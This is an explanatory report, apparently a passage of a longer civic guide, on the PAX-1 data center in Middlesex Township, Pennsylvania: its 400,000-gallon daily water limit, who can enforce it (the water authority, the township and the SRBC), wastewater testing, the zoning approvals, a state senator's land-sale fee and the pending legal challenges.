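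The study may also overestimate cooling water. Han and colleagues calculated that its baseline implies about 1.58 liters of on-site water per kilowatt-hour nationwide, whereas company reports for 2024 suggest about 0.53. Reducing on-site water use to match would lower the range from 6–10 million people to roughly 5–8 million. The electricity estimates are also uncertain. Changing a single assumption, such as how long servers last or how many go to the United States, moved the total water footprint by as much as 43%.

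### Small for the country, large for one utility

US data centers directly consumed an estimated 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, according to Flow Water Advocates (2026), a Michigan group. That averages 48 million gpd, and PAX-1 would add about a quarter of 1% on a day at its limit. Pennsylvania's public water suppliers withdraw 1.33 billion gpd, and PAX-1's allocation is 0.03% of that. Yencha's slides consider 40 new data centers using 500,000 gpd each, which together would add about 0.4% to the state's withdrawals.

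These percentages don't help a utility that is short of water, because it can't draw on the rest of the state. Electricity moves between states over shared lines, but water is difficult and expensive to move long distances, and a new source can take years to develop. Middlesex depends on three wells, and PAX-1's allocation is about a fifth of the authority's supply.

Even modest requests can require expensive work. Han and colleagues describe a technology company that agreed to pay $25 million for water and sewer improvements in Leesburg, Virginia, to secure about 640,000 gpd. That is $39 per gallon of daily capacity, close to the $35.25 for PAX-1. In a Wisconsin town, upgrades to meet a request for 1.2 million gpd reportedly cost the developer over $100 million, or more than $83 per gallon.

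A utility's size largely determines whether it can take on a customer like PAX-1. The last nationwide federal survey of spare treatment capacity dates from 2006, but Han and colleagues think utilities now have a similar amount or less.

| People served by the utility | Average spare capacity, gpd | Share that 400,000 gpd would take |
|---|---|---|
| 501–3,300 | 340,000 | 118% |
| 3,301–10,000 | 680,000 | 59% |
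| 10,001–50,000 | 840,000 | 48% |
| 50,001–100,000 | 2.48 million | 16% |
| 100,001–500,000 | 3.86 million | 10% |
| Over 500,000 | 9.41 million | 4% |

The authority estimates that it has 910,000 gallons a day to spare, which puts it in a better position than the average utility serving up to 50,000 people. But it is promising 44% of that water to one customer. The same amount would typically be 4% of a big-city system's spare water.

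## Who can hold the data center to the limit?

The authority has the most direct control over PAX-1's water use because it runs the meters and the pipes. The township has weaker control, through a written promise that the developer won't request more than 400,000 gpd, which probably stops applying once the authority has more capacity. The SRBC can limit how much water the campus evaporates. Its published rules suggest that PAX-1 will need its approval, although a township official told residents otherwise. State regulators deal mainly with the wastewater.

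### The authority's meters and valves

At the supervisors' workshop on February 27, 2026, residents asked what would happen if the data center exceeded its approved water use. Officials answered that the authority tracks usage precisely and is responsible for enforcement, billing and potential penalties, according to Middlesex Township's minutes. They also acknowledged that monitoring and enforcement would be "an ongoing challenge". The minutes don't specify how large a penalty would be or when the authority would impose one.

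Those terms would normally be in the authority's contract with the developer or in its general rules for customers. Pennsylvania DEP's *Southcentral Regional Office* page lists a "Water and Sewer Tapping Fee Payment Agreement" from the authority among the project's documents. The title closely matches the $14.1 million deal reported in February and is the best evidence so far that the authority is the other party and the money is for tapping fees. But a fee contract may include little about overuse, so the authority's general rules could matter just as much.

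Even without a special penalty, the authority could bill the campus for the extra water and charge another tapping fee. That might not stop the overuse, because at the February rate the one-time fee for another 50,000 gpd would be only about $1.8 million. A tenant with servers to cool would probably pay it readily. The authority would also earn money from the extra sales, which gives its board a reason to be lenient in years when the wells have plenty of water.

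The authority could enforce the limit more reliably with a valve than with a fee. The valve would cap the flow at about 278 gallons per minute, which adds up to 400,000 gallons over 24 hours. Most large customers need water in bursts, but PAX-1 could accept this cap because it plans to fill large tanks and draw on them during hot afternoons. Water for firefighting would need a separate arrangement.

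Measuring the total could be harder than reading one meter. In May, Nick Long, presenting the plans for the developer, told the Middlesex Township Planning Commission that the tanks would hold only cooling water and that drinking water for the buildings would come through separate connections, according to the commission's minutes. The Phase 2 plan also shows a small building that is that campus's main utility access point. If the other campuses have something similar, the authority will have to add up readings from several meters to find out whether PAX-1 is within its limit.

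Having several tenants could complicate enforcement further. If three companies each occupied a campus and assumed a limit of 150,000 gpd, all three could stay within that figure while the whole site used 450,000 gpd. The authority would need either a separate limit for each campus or one customer responsible for the total.

The authority must also read the meters every day, because a monthly bill may not show large daily peaks. A customer that takes 600,000 gpd for 10 days and 300,000 gpd for the next 20 averages exactly 400,000 gpd for the month. But it exceeds its limit by 50% on each of the first 10 days, which would probably be the hottest of the month, when other customers also use the most. The article GovTech carried treated the allocation as a daily cap, and the contract should too.

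### The developer's promise to the township

The township has its own agreement on water. Clause 8 of the amendment covering Phase 1B, the first data center buildings, commits the developer and its successors not to ask the authority for more than 400,000 gallons a day, based on the authority's "current capacity".

The clause has some value because the developer has promised not to ask for any of the 510,000 gpd that the authority would still have to spare. Without the clause, a tenant that found the campus short of water in its first hot summer could apply for more.

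However, the words "current capacity" limit the promise. They most naturally mean that the developer won't ask for more of the water the authority can supply today. The second well will add capacity when it opens, and the developer could ask for that water without breaking the promise.

Igal Feibush's 2025 letter supports this reading. He kept open the option of more water from the second well and wrote that the design meant "maintaining flexibility as the township's water system expands". Under the clause, the developer seems to have given up very little that it had asked to keep.

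A resident could argue more strictly that "based on" only explains how the parties arrived at 400,000 gallons a day, and that the promise has no end date. That reading is possible, but the parties could have left out the reference to capacity if they had wanted a permanent limit. If a court found the wording ambiguous, it might look at the history, and Feibush's letter would then help the developer.

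It is also unclear what counts as capacity. The authority could gain water without opening a well, for example by installing a larger pump or buying more from South Middleton. It could also redo its analysis and conclude that the existing wells have 1.1 million gpd to spare instead of 910,000. The clause contains neither figure, so the two sides could disagree about whether capacity had changed.

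The table applies the clause to some situations that could come up.

| What happens | Does the clause forbid it? |
|---|---|
| The developer requests 500,000 gpd before the second well opens | Yes |
| The developer requests 500,000 gpd because the second well has opened | Probably not |
| The campus draws 450,000 gallons in a day without asking | No, because the clause covers only requests |
| The authority offers more water without a request | No |
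| A tenant requests its own allocation | Unclear, because a tenant may not be a "successor" |
| The developer arranges to use treated wastewater from another supplier | No |

The third row matters most for daily enforcement. The township could not use clause 8 to punish overuse, since drawing too much water is different from requesting a larger allocation. Only the authority's own contract and rules would cover overuse.

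A stronger clause would be easy to write. The developer could promise that the whole site will take at most 400,000 gallons from the authority on any day, and that any increase needs written consent from both the authority and the supervisors. The site could still get more water after the second well opens, but the supervisors would have to approve it in public.

### What the township could do about a breach

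Middlesex Township could sue if the developer broke the promise. The amendment requires the developer to pay the township's costs and reasonable attorney's fees if the developer breaches the agreement or the township has to enforce any of its terms. That makes a lawsuit more realistic for a small township facing a well-funded company.

The amendment sets no fixed penalty for requesting more water. The township would also struggle to prove it had lost money, because the water belongs to the authority's system. A court order to withdraw the request would be more useful than damages.

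The $21.75 million of security for Phase 1B wouldn't help either, because it covers only unfinished construction work and not water use.

The authority can refuse a request without the clause. The clause would matter if the authority wanted to approve one and the township objected. That may not happen often, because the supervisors appoint the authority's board. The supervisors could also agree to change the clause. Residents therefore depend on future supervisors wanting to keep the limit.

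If the developer sells the whole site or Lot 1B, the land for the first campus, the buyer must sign a new agreement on substantially the same terms or take over the existing one. The amendment doesn't mention a buyer who acquires only the land for the second or third campus. The word "successors" in the water clause may cover that buyer, but the agreements for the later phases should repeat the promise to make sure.

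All of this assumes that the final text matches the copy the township posted, which seems to be a draft. Its signature lines and the spaces for the Phase 1B plan's dates are blank, and a word-processing error message appears at the top of the pages. It dates the main developer's agreement August 19, 2026, but the township's copy of that agreement is dated September 2. The supervisors made signing the amendment a condition of their preliminary approval of Phase 1B in May, so a signed version should exist before the township releases the plan for recording. Residents who want to rely on the water clause should ask for that version.

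### Notes on the plans, and fines

The township can also enforce promises through notes on the plans it approves. On February 27, Pam Wenner of Fieldstone Drive asked whether the township could penalize a developer that failed to keep its commitments or reinterpreted them later. Keith Brenneman, the township's solicitor, replied that the township lists specific requirements in notes on each plan it approves. It can enforce those notes and impose fines for ordinance violations.

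Two complaints at the July 1 meeting show the difference this makes. Earl Beam of Country Club Road said that an earth bank along the road was well above the approved 12 feet and blocked his view. Long acknowledged that it was a few feet higher than the plans showed and said the developer could lower it. Mike Hess, the township's reviewing engineer, said he would raise it at the next construction site meeting. Beam also said that residents had been told work would start at 7 a.m., but crews were arriving as early as 6. The zoning officer, Mark Carpenter, had confirmed earlier that no ordinance limits construction hours, according to Middlesex Township's minutes. Beam could cite an approved plan on the height of the bank, but on the hours he could cite only what residents had been told.

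The water limit would be more secure if it were written on the plans rather than in meeting minutes. Charles Courtney, the developer's lawyer, told the planning commission in May that a plan note already prohibits wells on the site. A similar note could state the daily limit for the whole campus and require daily meter readings. It would give the township its own power to enforce the limit if the authority were reluctant to do so.

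The fines are unlikely to worry a large technology company. Pennsylvania's planning law generally caps them at $500 per violation, plus court costs and the township's legal fees. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a full year would come to $182,500 in fines. The township can also ask a court to order the violator to stop, which the company would take much more seriously.

### Does PAX-1 need a permit from the SRBC?

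On July 1, Phil Neiderer replied to Andrew Dymski of Bernheisel Bridge Road that municipal water use needs no SRBC permit. He was right about taking the water but probably wrong about evaporating it.

The Susquehanna River Basin Commission (SRBC) separately reviews withdrawals of 100,000 gallons per day (gpd) or more and consumptive use of 20,000 gpd or more, both as 30-day averages. A data center that buys all its water from a public utility doesn't need a withdrawal approval, because the SRBC already regulates the utility's sources. But it does need approval if its consumptive use reaches the threshold, according to the SRBC's *Data Centers & Water Use* page.

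PAX-1 would probably cross the threshold easily. An average of 20,000 gpd over 30 days is 600,000 gallons. By the developer's figures, the campus would consume about 127,000 gallons on a day when it reached its limit, so five such days in a month would put it over the threshold.

The full campus could even cross the threshold in one afternoon. In the earlier example of five hours at 90°F, it evaporates about 660,000 gallons, which averages 22,000 gpd over 30 days. The first campus alone would need three afternoons like that. Storing the water beforehand wouldn't help, because the threshold depends on how much water evaporates, not when it left the main.

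Neiderer could still be right for a while. The first two buildings are due to have conventional rooftop cooling, which normally uses little or no water, so they might stay below 20,000 gpd on their own. Switching to almost entirely dry cooling could keep the whole campus below that threshold. The SRBC may also have been answering a narrower question about withdrawals. But the developer has described evaporative cooling for most of the buildings, and the SRBC's rules require a data center that will reach the threshold to get approval before it operates.

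Amazon's campus in Salem Township is a useful precedent because it also buys water from a utility, the public system in Berwick. PA Environment Daily's *Susquehanna River Basin Commission Approves Water Withdrawal Requests* (2026) reported that the SRBC increased the campus's approved consumptive use from 60,000 to 129,000 gpd. If that campus needed approval to evaporate 60,000 gpd, a customer of the Middlesex system would probably need it to evaporate 127,000 gpd.

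PAX-1 does not seem to have applied by July. Amazon's was the only hyperscale data center in the basin with SRBC approval in early 2026, and Neiderer's answer suggests that the township wasn't expecting an application for PAX-1. Residents can check on WAAV, the SRBC's online portal, which shows both pending applications and approved projects.

Dymski also asked whether the township's own zoning ordinance still required an SRBC permit. The minutes record no answer. If the ordinance does require one, the township could on its own refuse to let the campus open without SRBC approval.

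### The simplified approval and its new hearing

PAX-1 could apply for a simplified approval called an ABR(e), short for "approval by rule, type (e)". It works like a general permit, in which the agency applies standard terms to a common kind of project. Projects can apply for it if their consumptive use relies only on public water, stormwater, wastewater or recycled water. The SRBC has used it for large water users since 2007.

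An ABR(e) usually involves less public scrutiny than other SRBC approvals. SRBC staff review the application, the applicant gives public notice, and people can comment in writing. The executive director can then approve it without taking it to the commission's quarterly public hearings.

The executive director has changed this for data centers because of the public interest in them. The Susquehanna River Basin Commission's *Public Hearing Requirement for Data Centers Seeking ABR(e) Approval* requires every such application to go to the next quarterly hearing, where the public can comment on the proposed water consumption. Residents can't veto a project there, but the hearing could be their best chance to get figures that the developer has not provided at township meetings, because the SRBC can't judge a project's consumptive use without an estimate of it.

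Approval by the Susquehanna River Basin Commission (SRBC) would also bring in a regulator that doesn't depend on PAX-1 for revenue from water sales. The commission requires approved users to report to it, makes scheduled and unannounced site visits, and has penalized violators. Its approvals expire, and renewal isn't automatic. Township officials haven't described any checks by the authority that are as thorough.

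The SRBC's approval would not replace the authority's limit, because it would apply to the water the campus consumes rather than the water it takes from the main. Suppose the SRBC allowed PAX-1 to consume 130,000 gpd. The campus could draw 500,000 gallons from the authority in a day and return 400,000 to the sewer. It would be well within its SRBC approval but would have taken 100,000 gallons more than the authority had promised it. On a hot day, the campus could also take exactly 400,000 gallons from the main but exceed its SRBC approval by evaporating much more than that from its tanks.

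The SRBC has some indirect influence over the supply. Courtney told residents in May that PAX-1's water would come from wells the SRBC had already approved. The authority can't pump more from those wells than their approvals allow, even if it has promised a customer more. The second well still needs the SRBC's permit, so the commission will also help decide how much new water the developer can ask for.

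### Sewage plans and discharge permits

Pennsylvania regulates the campus's sewage more closely than the water it takes in. Under Act 537, the state's sewage planning law, a municipality has to plan for the sewage from a large new development before the development connects to the sewer. The Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) reviews whether the pipes and the treatment plant can handle the flow.

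This review has at least begun for PAX-1. Besides the tapping fee agreement, Pennsylvania DEP's page lists a sewage planning checklist, a letter from the authority and the authority's resolution to revise the sewage plan for the new development. The list doesn't include an approval, though DEP may not post every decision there.

Sewage planning could indirectly limit the campus's water use. The developer has estimated that the campus will produce up to 273,000 gallons of wastewater a day. If the state approves the sewer connection for about that amount and the campus later wants to discharge much more, the authority may have to revise the sewage plan again. But sewage planning would not limit the water lost to evaporation, which never reaches the sewer.

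A data center that releases cooling water into a stream may need a federal discharge permit, which Pennsylvania's DEP issues under Chapter 92A of its regulations, according to the state handout *DEP's Oversight of Data Center Development*. PAX-1 plans to send its wastewater to the public sewer instead. The treatment plant's operator would then hold the permit for the treated water that reaches a stream, and would have to make sure that the campus's wastewater didn't cause the plant to violate its own limits.

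The developer has also needed a state permit for earth-moving and stormwater, but that permit covers mud and runoff during construction and is unrelated to the 400,000 gallons a day.

A township that relies on DEP to notice a problem first may wait a long time, because the agency has many other projects to oversee. In May 2026 it was considering permits for 17 data center proposals and knew of 34 more, according to PA Environment Daily's *DEP Considering Permits For 17 A.I. Data Center Projects* (2026). John Ryder, the DEP official in charge of field operations, said that the number of staff available to work on them had been on his mind for two years.

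### Monthly wastewater tests

The September 2026 side letter between Middlesex Township and the developer lets the township require the developer to test its industrial wastewater monthly for 24 months and have a state-accredited laboratory analyze the samples. The developer must send the results to the township and the authority by the end of the following month. If a result exceeds a permit limit, the developer must address it promptly.

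The letter lists 21 things to measure. They include 11 metals, cyanide, toxic organic compounds, oil and grease, suspended solids, temperature, acidity and flow.

The main weakness is that the 24 months of tests begin only at "Completion of Construction", which the main developer's agreement defines as the later of the last building receiving its certificate of occupancy and the township releasing the security for the required improvements. The developer advertises power for the first campus in 2027 and for the third in 2029. Read literally, the letter requires no tests for the first two years or more that the first campus runs, and the tests could end in the early 2030s. The authority has said it plans to sample the cooling wastewater itself, which would fill the gap if sampling starts when the first building opens.

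The list also leaves out the substances most likely to build up. The campus would soften its hard water and then recirculate it, and both steps tend to raise the level of dissolved salt in the wastewater. The tests cover suspended solids, which are particles floating in the water, but not total dissolved solids or chloride. Chlorine isn't on the list either, although the developer's team has talked about balancing the chlorine in its stored water.

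The developer expects PAX-1 to discharge little or nothing in winter, so perhaps only half of the 24 monthly samples would contain much cooling water. Weekly samples from June to September would reveal more for about the same cost.

Including flow in the tests is helpful because the difference between the water drawn and the wastewater returned is a rough measure of consumptive use, but one reading a month is too few. The developer will presumably run a flow meter continuously, and reporting the daily totals would cost very little.

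The noise section of the same letter is a better model. It requires an independent consultant to monitor the sound at the property line and the developer to post the results on a public website at least once a month. The wastewater section doesn't require publication, so a resident might have to file a public records request to see the results. If the developer published its daily water use as it must publish its noise levels, anyone could check whether it stayed within the 400,000-gallon limit.

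### New rules from Harrisburg

A debate over data centers' demand for water was under way in the state capital by March 2026, the Altoona Mirror reported. The state House has passed a bill on reporting data centers' water use. A reporting law could produce the annual figure that planning commissioners have asked for, but it wouldn't lower PAX-1's limit or punish the campus for exceeding it. Unless the bill becomes law, any duty to report would have to come from an SRBC approval or the developer's local agreements.

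Governor Josh Shapiro has asked companies to accept a set of requirements for data centers. He outlined them in his February 2026 budget address, and they included high standards of environmental protection, particularly for conserving water. Amazon and the data center company QTS agreed to follow them on December 4, according to Jad (2026) in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette article *Developers, including Amazon, are aligning with Shapiro's data center requirements*.

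Amazon's commitment covers its projects in three northeastern counties. Cumberland County is in south-central Pennsylvania, so the commitment wouldn't automatically apply to PAX-1 even if Amazon became the tenant. But Jad reported that it could set the standard for Amazon's future projects in western Pennsylvania. Middlesex residents could reasonably ask any tenant for the same terms. They would have the most influence while the developer still needs the township supervisors' final approval for the later campuses.

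## How was the project approved, and can it still be stopped?

The township lost most of its power to refuse PAX-1 in the summer of 2025, after the supervisors rezoned the land and the developer filed a plan under the new rules. The supervisors then approved the campus in stages during 2026. Opponents could still win in court, and most of the buildings needed final approval after the supervisors' vote on September 2. But contractors have been working on the site since at least the spring, so delays and tighter conditions seem more likely than cancellation.

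### The rezoning of 2025

On February 27, 2026, Phil Neiderer, vice-chairman of the Middlesex Township supervisors, gave a history of the project in response to questions at a planning commission meeting that month about how it had got to this point. The dates below for 2024 and 2025 come from that history, which appears in the township's minutes. Later dates come from township minutes and agreements and from WHP 580.

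| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 25, 2024 | The supervisors hear the first presentation, support the idea and refer it to the planning commission |
| April 25, 2025 | The developer presents again, and county planners recommend the rezoning, with comments |
| May 27, 2025 | The planning commission unanimously recommends the rezoning |
| May 30, 2025 | The supervisors unanimously create a data center overlay district on the land |
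| July 24, 2025 | The developer files a phasing plan for the campus |
| September 3, 2025 | The supervisors adopt a new zoning ordinance for the whole township |
| January 5, 2026 | The supervisors give preliminary approval to dividing the land into five lots |
| March 4, 2026 | They give preliminary approval to Phase 1A (substations, road and water main) |
| May 2026 | They give preliminary approval to Phase 1B, the first six data center buildings |
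| July 1, 2026 | They give preliminary approval to Phase 2 and to Phase 1C, a temporary construction yard |
| September 2, 2026 | They vote 2–0 for the project's "first phase" |

An overlay district adds rules to the existing zoning of particular land. This one allows data centers **by right**, which means a developer whose plans meet the township's ordinances needs no special permission for that use.

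The decisive steps happened quickly. At the April workshop, the developer stressed that the project was urgent because of its power allocation and funding. The supervisors adopted the overlay five weeks later, three days after the planning commission recommended it. Nobody from the public commented at the commission's meeting. The joint venture bought most of the land in June and filed its phasing plan eight weeks after the rezoning. Neiderer said this filing gave the developer vested rights under the zoning then in force.

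He also told residents that the process had taken place at advertised public meetings over about 18 months. The first presentation was 16 months before he spoke, but the supervisors made their most important decision only seven months after that presentation.

### What the vote on September 2 approved

The township supervisors almost certainly gave final approval to Phase 1B on September 2. Middlesex Township's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for that evening lists seven possible motions on PAX-1: four on agreements with the developer, one on sewage planning, one on the final plan for Phase 1B, and one on the preliminary plan for Phase 3, the third campus. WHP 580 reported that the supervisors approved the "first phase" and the Community Benefits Agreement after nearly four hours of public comment, much of it opposed. The Phase 1B plan is the only item on the agenda that fits the description "first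 phase."

The station's short, AI-assisted report doesn't mention Phase 3. The supervisors' deadline for acting on that plan was the same day, so they must have approved it, rejected it or obtained another extension, or else it gained automatic approval under state law. Middlesex Township's *Special Meeting Revised Agenda* (2026) and the agendas before and after it show that the developer had already extended the deadline twice that summer, from August 5 to August 19 and then to September 2.

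Final approval of Phase 1B covers six of the 16 buildings. The other ten belong to the second and third campuses, whose final plans were not on the September agenda.

### What the township could refuse, and when

Pennsylvania municipalities can't ban a lawful use of property altogether, a rule cited in *Plymouth Township’s council released a statement on data center application* on *MoreThanTheCurve.com*, a local news site near Philadelphia. A township must therefore allow data centers somewhere within its borders, but it needn't allow them on every large tract.

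If a township makes too little room for data centers, a landowner can file a substantive validity challenge, which argues that the content of the zoning ordinance is unlawful. Brewster Land Company filed one against Dorrance Township, in northeastern Pennsylvania, where the ordinance allows data centers only in industrial zones. The Times Leader reported that the company had not applied to build a data center. A landowner who wins such a case can often build on its own land, even if the township would have preferred another site. Middlesex therefore had a sensible reason to choose a place for data centers before a landowner did.

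But the township didn't have to pick this place or allow the use by right, and Neiderer acknowledged both points in February 2026. The supervisors could have made data centers a **conditional use**, which requires a public hearing at which the board checks the project against specific criteria and can attach conditions. East Vincent Township, in Chester County, unanimously rejected a data center through that process in May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The developer planned to appeal. A board generally has to approve an application that meets the criteria, but the process would have given Middlesex residents a formal hearing on PAX-1 itself.

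Three rules narrowed the choice after July 2025:

- **Vested rights.** A township must generally judge a plan by the ordinances in force when the developer filed it. Stricter zoning adopted in 2026 would apply to the next data center but not to PAX-1.
- **Good faith.** Keith Brenneman, the township's solicitor, told the supervisors that they had to discuss disputed requirements with the developer and give it a reasonable chance to fix its plans. They could deny a plan if the developer ignored their comments for a long time, but he said that hadn't happened.
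- **Automatic approval.** If the supervisors don't decide by the deadline and the developer won't extend it, the plan counts as approved.

The last rule dominated the meeting on July 1. Kyle Gerber of Bernheisel Bridge Road asked how the supervisors could approve Phase 2 before seeing renderings of the view from the Appalachian Trail. Neiderer replied that the developer wouldn't agree to an extension and that doing nothing would mean automatic approval, according to Middlesex Township's minutes. Beth Legore of Teaberry Drive asked whether the supervisors could abstain, and got much the same answer.

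Neiderer was right that the plan would have been approved automatically if the supervisors did nothing, but they could also have voted no by the deadline and listed the ordinance requirements it failed to meet. Anthony Township in Montour County turned away a data center because its plans didn't meet local requirements, News From The States reported. A denial in Middlesex would have been riskier to defend, because the developer had agreed to satisfy the township engineers' remaining comments on Phase 2, and a court might well have ruled that the supervisors acted in bad faith. Automatic approval would have been worse for residents than the vote, because the township could have lost the conditions it attached, including the ban on wells.

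The supervisors had more freedom over waivers. For Phase 2 alone, they granted 13 waivers, modifications and deferrals. Some were trivial, such as the scale of a map, but others affected the design, including relief from the rule that runoff should mainly soak into the ground where it falls. Justin Ross, the developer's engineer, had said in February that about 60% of the site absorbs little or no water, so the developer needed that relief. Refusing it might have forced a redesign. A refusal would also have been hard to justify on engineering grounds, because state regulators accept the alternative basins that the developer proposed.

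| Decision | Before the rezoning in May 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether data centers may go on this land | Free to refuse | Too late for PAX-1 |
| Whether to require a conditional use hearing | Free to require one | Too late for PAX-1 |
| Plans that break an ordinance | None filed yet | Could reject them, after a chance to fix them |
| Waivers | None requested yet | Could refuse them |
| Protections beyond the ordinances | Could negotiate while the developer still needed the rezoning | Could only ask |
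| Data centers on other land | Free to refuse | Free to refuse |

The township probably lost the most by rushing on the item in the fifth row. In July 2026, resident John Manta asked what the township could do if the developer rejected terms the township wanted. Neiderer said its options might be limited for anything that existing rules didn't require. The township probably had more leverage a year earlier, when the developer needed a favor from the supervisors and was in a hurry to get it.

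### The officials' case

The project came up at public meetings in October and November 2024, and an article described it that December, so the supervisors did not hide it. County planners and the township's own planning commission both recommended the rezoning. The land might have been developed even without the data center, since an earlier owner had approval for about 1,000 homes there.

Officials can also argue that they bargained well from a weak position. According to Middlesex Township's minutes for July 31, the developer's first draft of the main agreement dealt mostly with stormwater upkeep and rebuilding Country Club Road. After six months of complaints, township staff added protections, including noise monitoring. They also asked for a decommissioning plan, which Pennsylvania requires for solar projects and cell towers but not for data centers. The voluntary benefits package grew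 from about $12.5 million in June to $14 million, and the project would also bring new tax revenue.

Neiderer and another supervisor toured data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, and the township's fire chief visited the same area to ask firefighters there about battery fires. Some residents accepted the result. Taylor Griffiths of Bayberry Road thanked officials for their openness in February and suggested using the project to pay for parks, first responders and low taxes. Tom Brickey of Elizabeth Way said he and his wife would try to reduce the harm to their neighborhood instead of fighting the project.

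### The residents' case

Brickey also said they had learned of the data center only after the approvals were in place. That is the residents' best complaint, because an advertised meeting isn't much use to people who don't know it concerns them. Cheri Basehore of Crabapple Way couldn't recall reading about the project in the township newsletter. Staff conceded in March that the quarterly newsletter sometimes misses recent news, according to planning commission minutes from Middlesex Township (2026). The developers held their public event in Carlisle on September 9, 2025, according to Pennsylvania Data Center Partners. By then the overlay was more than three months old, and the developer had filed the plan that fixed its rights.

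The township also rezoned without an up-to-date comprehensive plan, the document that is supposed to guide zoning. Its plan dates from 2003, and state law calls for a review every ten years. Robynn Eppley, a planning commissioner who helped rewrite the zoning ordinance, said the people working on it had repeatedly noted that the plan was out of date. She also complained that when the commission reviewed Phase 1A, the developer's team handed it a new version of a document at the meeting and expected a decision that night.

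Residents have a strong technical objection to the township's noise limit, which is 70 dBA at the property line. A normal conversation at one commission meeting measured about 50 to 60 dBA. The "A" means the scale gives less weight to low-pitched sound, as human hearing does. Andrew Dymski of Bernheisel Bridge Road pointed out that large data centers can produce a low hum, and asked for a second limit on the C-weighted scale, which counts more of it. The developer predicts levels well under 70 dBA in normal operation, but a campus could meet that limit and still produce a hum that people hear in bed.

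The health concerns are harder to judge. Resident Viola Byerly was worried about diesel exhaust from the about 530 backup generators the campus would have, but the exposure depends on how often they run. Neiderer expected the operator to test them in groups and said that state limits would provide more information later. Another resident, Susan Mayer, told the supervisors in February 2026 that she opposed the data center and was concerned about its water use, according to Middlesex Township's minutes.

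Manta cited research that he said showed data centers warming the area within three miles by 14 to 17 degrees, and Neiderer asked him to send the studies. Those figures look far too high. If PAX-1's 1.35 gigawatts of heat spread evenly over that area, it would add about 18 watts per square meter, roughly a tenth of the average from sunlight. That could noticeably warm the air near the buildings, but not by 14 degrees three miles away.

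Residents have also questioned the independence of Livic Civil, the firm that prepared the environmental report. Dymski said the firm shared ownership interests with an entity connected to the project, and he asked the supervisors to find out who stood to gain. The applicant answered that there was no legal conflict of interest. David Wenner of Fieldstone Drive replied that it still looked like one. Township consultants reviewed the developer's report, but commissioning an independent study would have been a stronger safeguard.

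The opponents had an ally outside the township, the Appalachian Trail Conservancy. In a January 2026 letter, *Pennsylvania Digital 1 (PAX-1) Data Center Proposal* (2026), the conservancy warned that the campus would be 0.3 miles from the Appalachian Trail and visible from several viewpoints. Gerber told the supervisors that the state's historic preservation office had found that the project would harm the trail.

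The most organized opposition comes from the Stewards of Cumberland County, a bipartisan group that wants to halt data center development. Its organizers said 300 people came to its June town hall at the Carlisle Theatre, where speakers covered water, power, zoning and state legislation. One organizer, John Werner, told Young that opponents have to fight these projects "at every municipal level". The developers are already exploring another campus in nearby Monroe Township, where they have acquired two properties.

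### The halt to further data center zoning

On February 27, 2026, Neiderer and William Goodhart, the two supervisors present, voted to halt further zoning changes for data centers until the township adopts a new comprehensive plan. The halt doesn't affect PAX-1.

It had an effect within a week. The Heckman family trust wanted to add about 214 acres on Harrisburg Pike, nearly a third the size of PAX-1, to the overlay. County planners had recommended against adding the land until the township updated its plan, according to Middlesex Township (2026). On March 4 the trust's lawyer asked only for a public hearing, and the supervisors declined to schedule one.

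The halt will probably last until at least mid-2027. In June the supervisors hired the engineering firm HRG to write the new plan for $73,270. HRG, which also reviews the PAX-1 plans for the township, has about 12 months to produce a draft. The supervisors put Manta and Kelly Brickey, both frequent critics of how the township has handled PAX-1, on the steering committee. But the supervisors imposed the halt only by motion, so a later board could undo it the same way.

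The PAX-1 overlay may help the township to defend the halt in court, because it can say that it already allows data centers somewhere.

### State Senator Rothman and the land sale

Greg Rothman, a state senator who also chairs Pennsylvania's Republican Party, has acknowledged that his family's real estate firm earned a fee from the $30 million sale of the land in June 2025. Rothman chairs the firm, RSR Realtors, which his father founded. He was the listing broker in 2017, when the owners tried to auction the property. Igal Feibush, who represented the seller and now heads one of the two companies behind PAX-1, told Young that Rothman received money for that work when the sale closed. Feibush wouldn't say how much, and Rothman didn't answer the question.

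Less than a month after the sale, Rothman introduced a bill to speed up permits for data centers. It would also have stopped municipalities from regulating them more strictly than other industries. Werner said that Rothman had ignored complaints about Middlesex and backed legislation to "disempower communities further" while having a financial stake in the project, at least at some point.

Rothman replied that he had no part in the 2025 sale and that RSR "has never been involved with the PAX-1 project". He said he believes in local control over data centers. Feibush said the two men hadn't discussed the bill before Rothman introduced it. A co-sponsor later removed the faster permits and the limits on local zoning from the bill, which has not otherwise advanced.

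The order of events supports part of Rothman's defense. The township adopted the overlay before the sale closed and before he introduced the bill, so the bill can't explain the rezoning. Nothing in Young's report suggests that he pressed the supervisors to approve it. The criticism of the bill itself is fairer. Rothman's firm had just earned a fee from a data center site when he proposed weakening the towns that might object to the next one, and voters could reasonably want to know how large the fee was.

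### The legal challenges

Opponents have challenged the project's rezoning and state permits and appealed some of the township's approvals, according to an August 2026 draft of the Community Benefits Agreement posted by Middlesex Township. Both sides expected more challenges. The draft doesn't name the challengers or mention any rulings.

The challenge to the rezoning poses the greatest risk to the developer. According to Middlesex Township's minutes, Neiderer told residents in June that an appeal over the township's zoning ordinances was pending before the Zoning Hearing Board, which decides local zoning disputes. Either side could appeal the board's decision to the county court. When a resident asked in July why the township had allowed data centers by right, Neiderer said he couldn't discuss it because of the litigation.

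Neiderer didn't explain the grounds of the appeal. Challengers in such cases often argue spot zoning, which means singling out one property for different treatment without a good planning reason. The old comprehensive plan would help them make that argument, while the size of the tract and the county's recommendation would help the township. The residents' best political complaint, late notice, may be less useful in court because Pennsylvania generally gives people only 30 days to challenge the way a municipality adopted an ordinance.

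Even a victory in court might not end the project. The developer's vested rights protect it from later changes to a valid ordinance, but probably protect it less if a court rules that the overlay was never valid. Without the overlay, though, Middlesex might not allow data centers anywhere. The developer could then bring its own challenge under the lawful-use rule and ask to build on the same land.

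Results elsewhere in Pennsylvania have been mixed:

- **East Whiteland Township:** In June 2026 a Chester County judge threw out an appeal against a 1.5-million-square-foot data center, calling it "frivolous" and far too late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He had denied another appeal against the same project that week.
- **Penn Forest Township:** The zoning board decided that it had no jurisdiction over a resident's challenge to a rezoning for data centers, according to Times News' *Penn Forest denies challenge to data ordinance*.
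- **Muncy Township:** A Lycoming County judge let two landowners continue their appeal against a data center that had gained automatic approval, according to Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Judge says appeal of Muncy Township data center’s ‘deemed approval’ can move* (2026).

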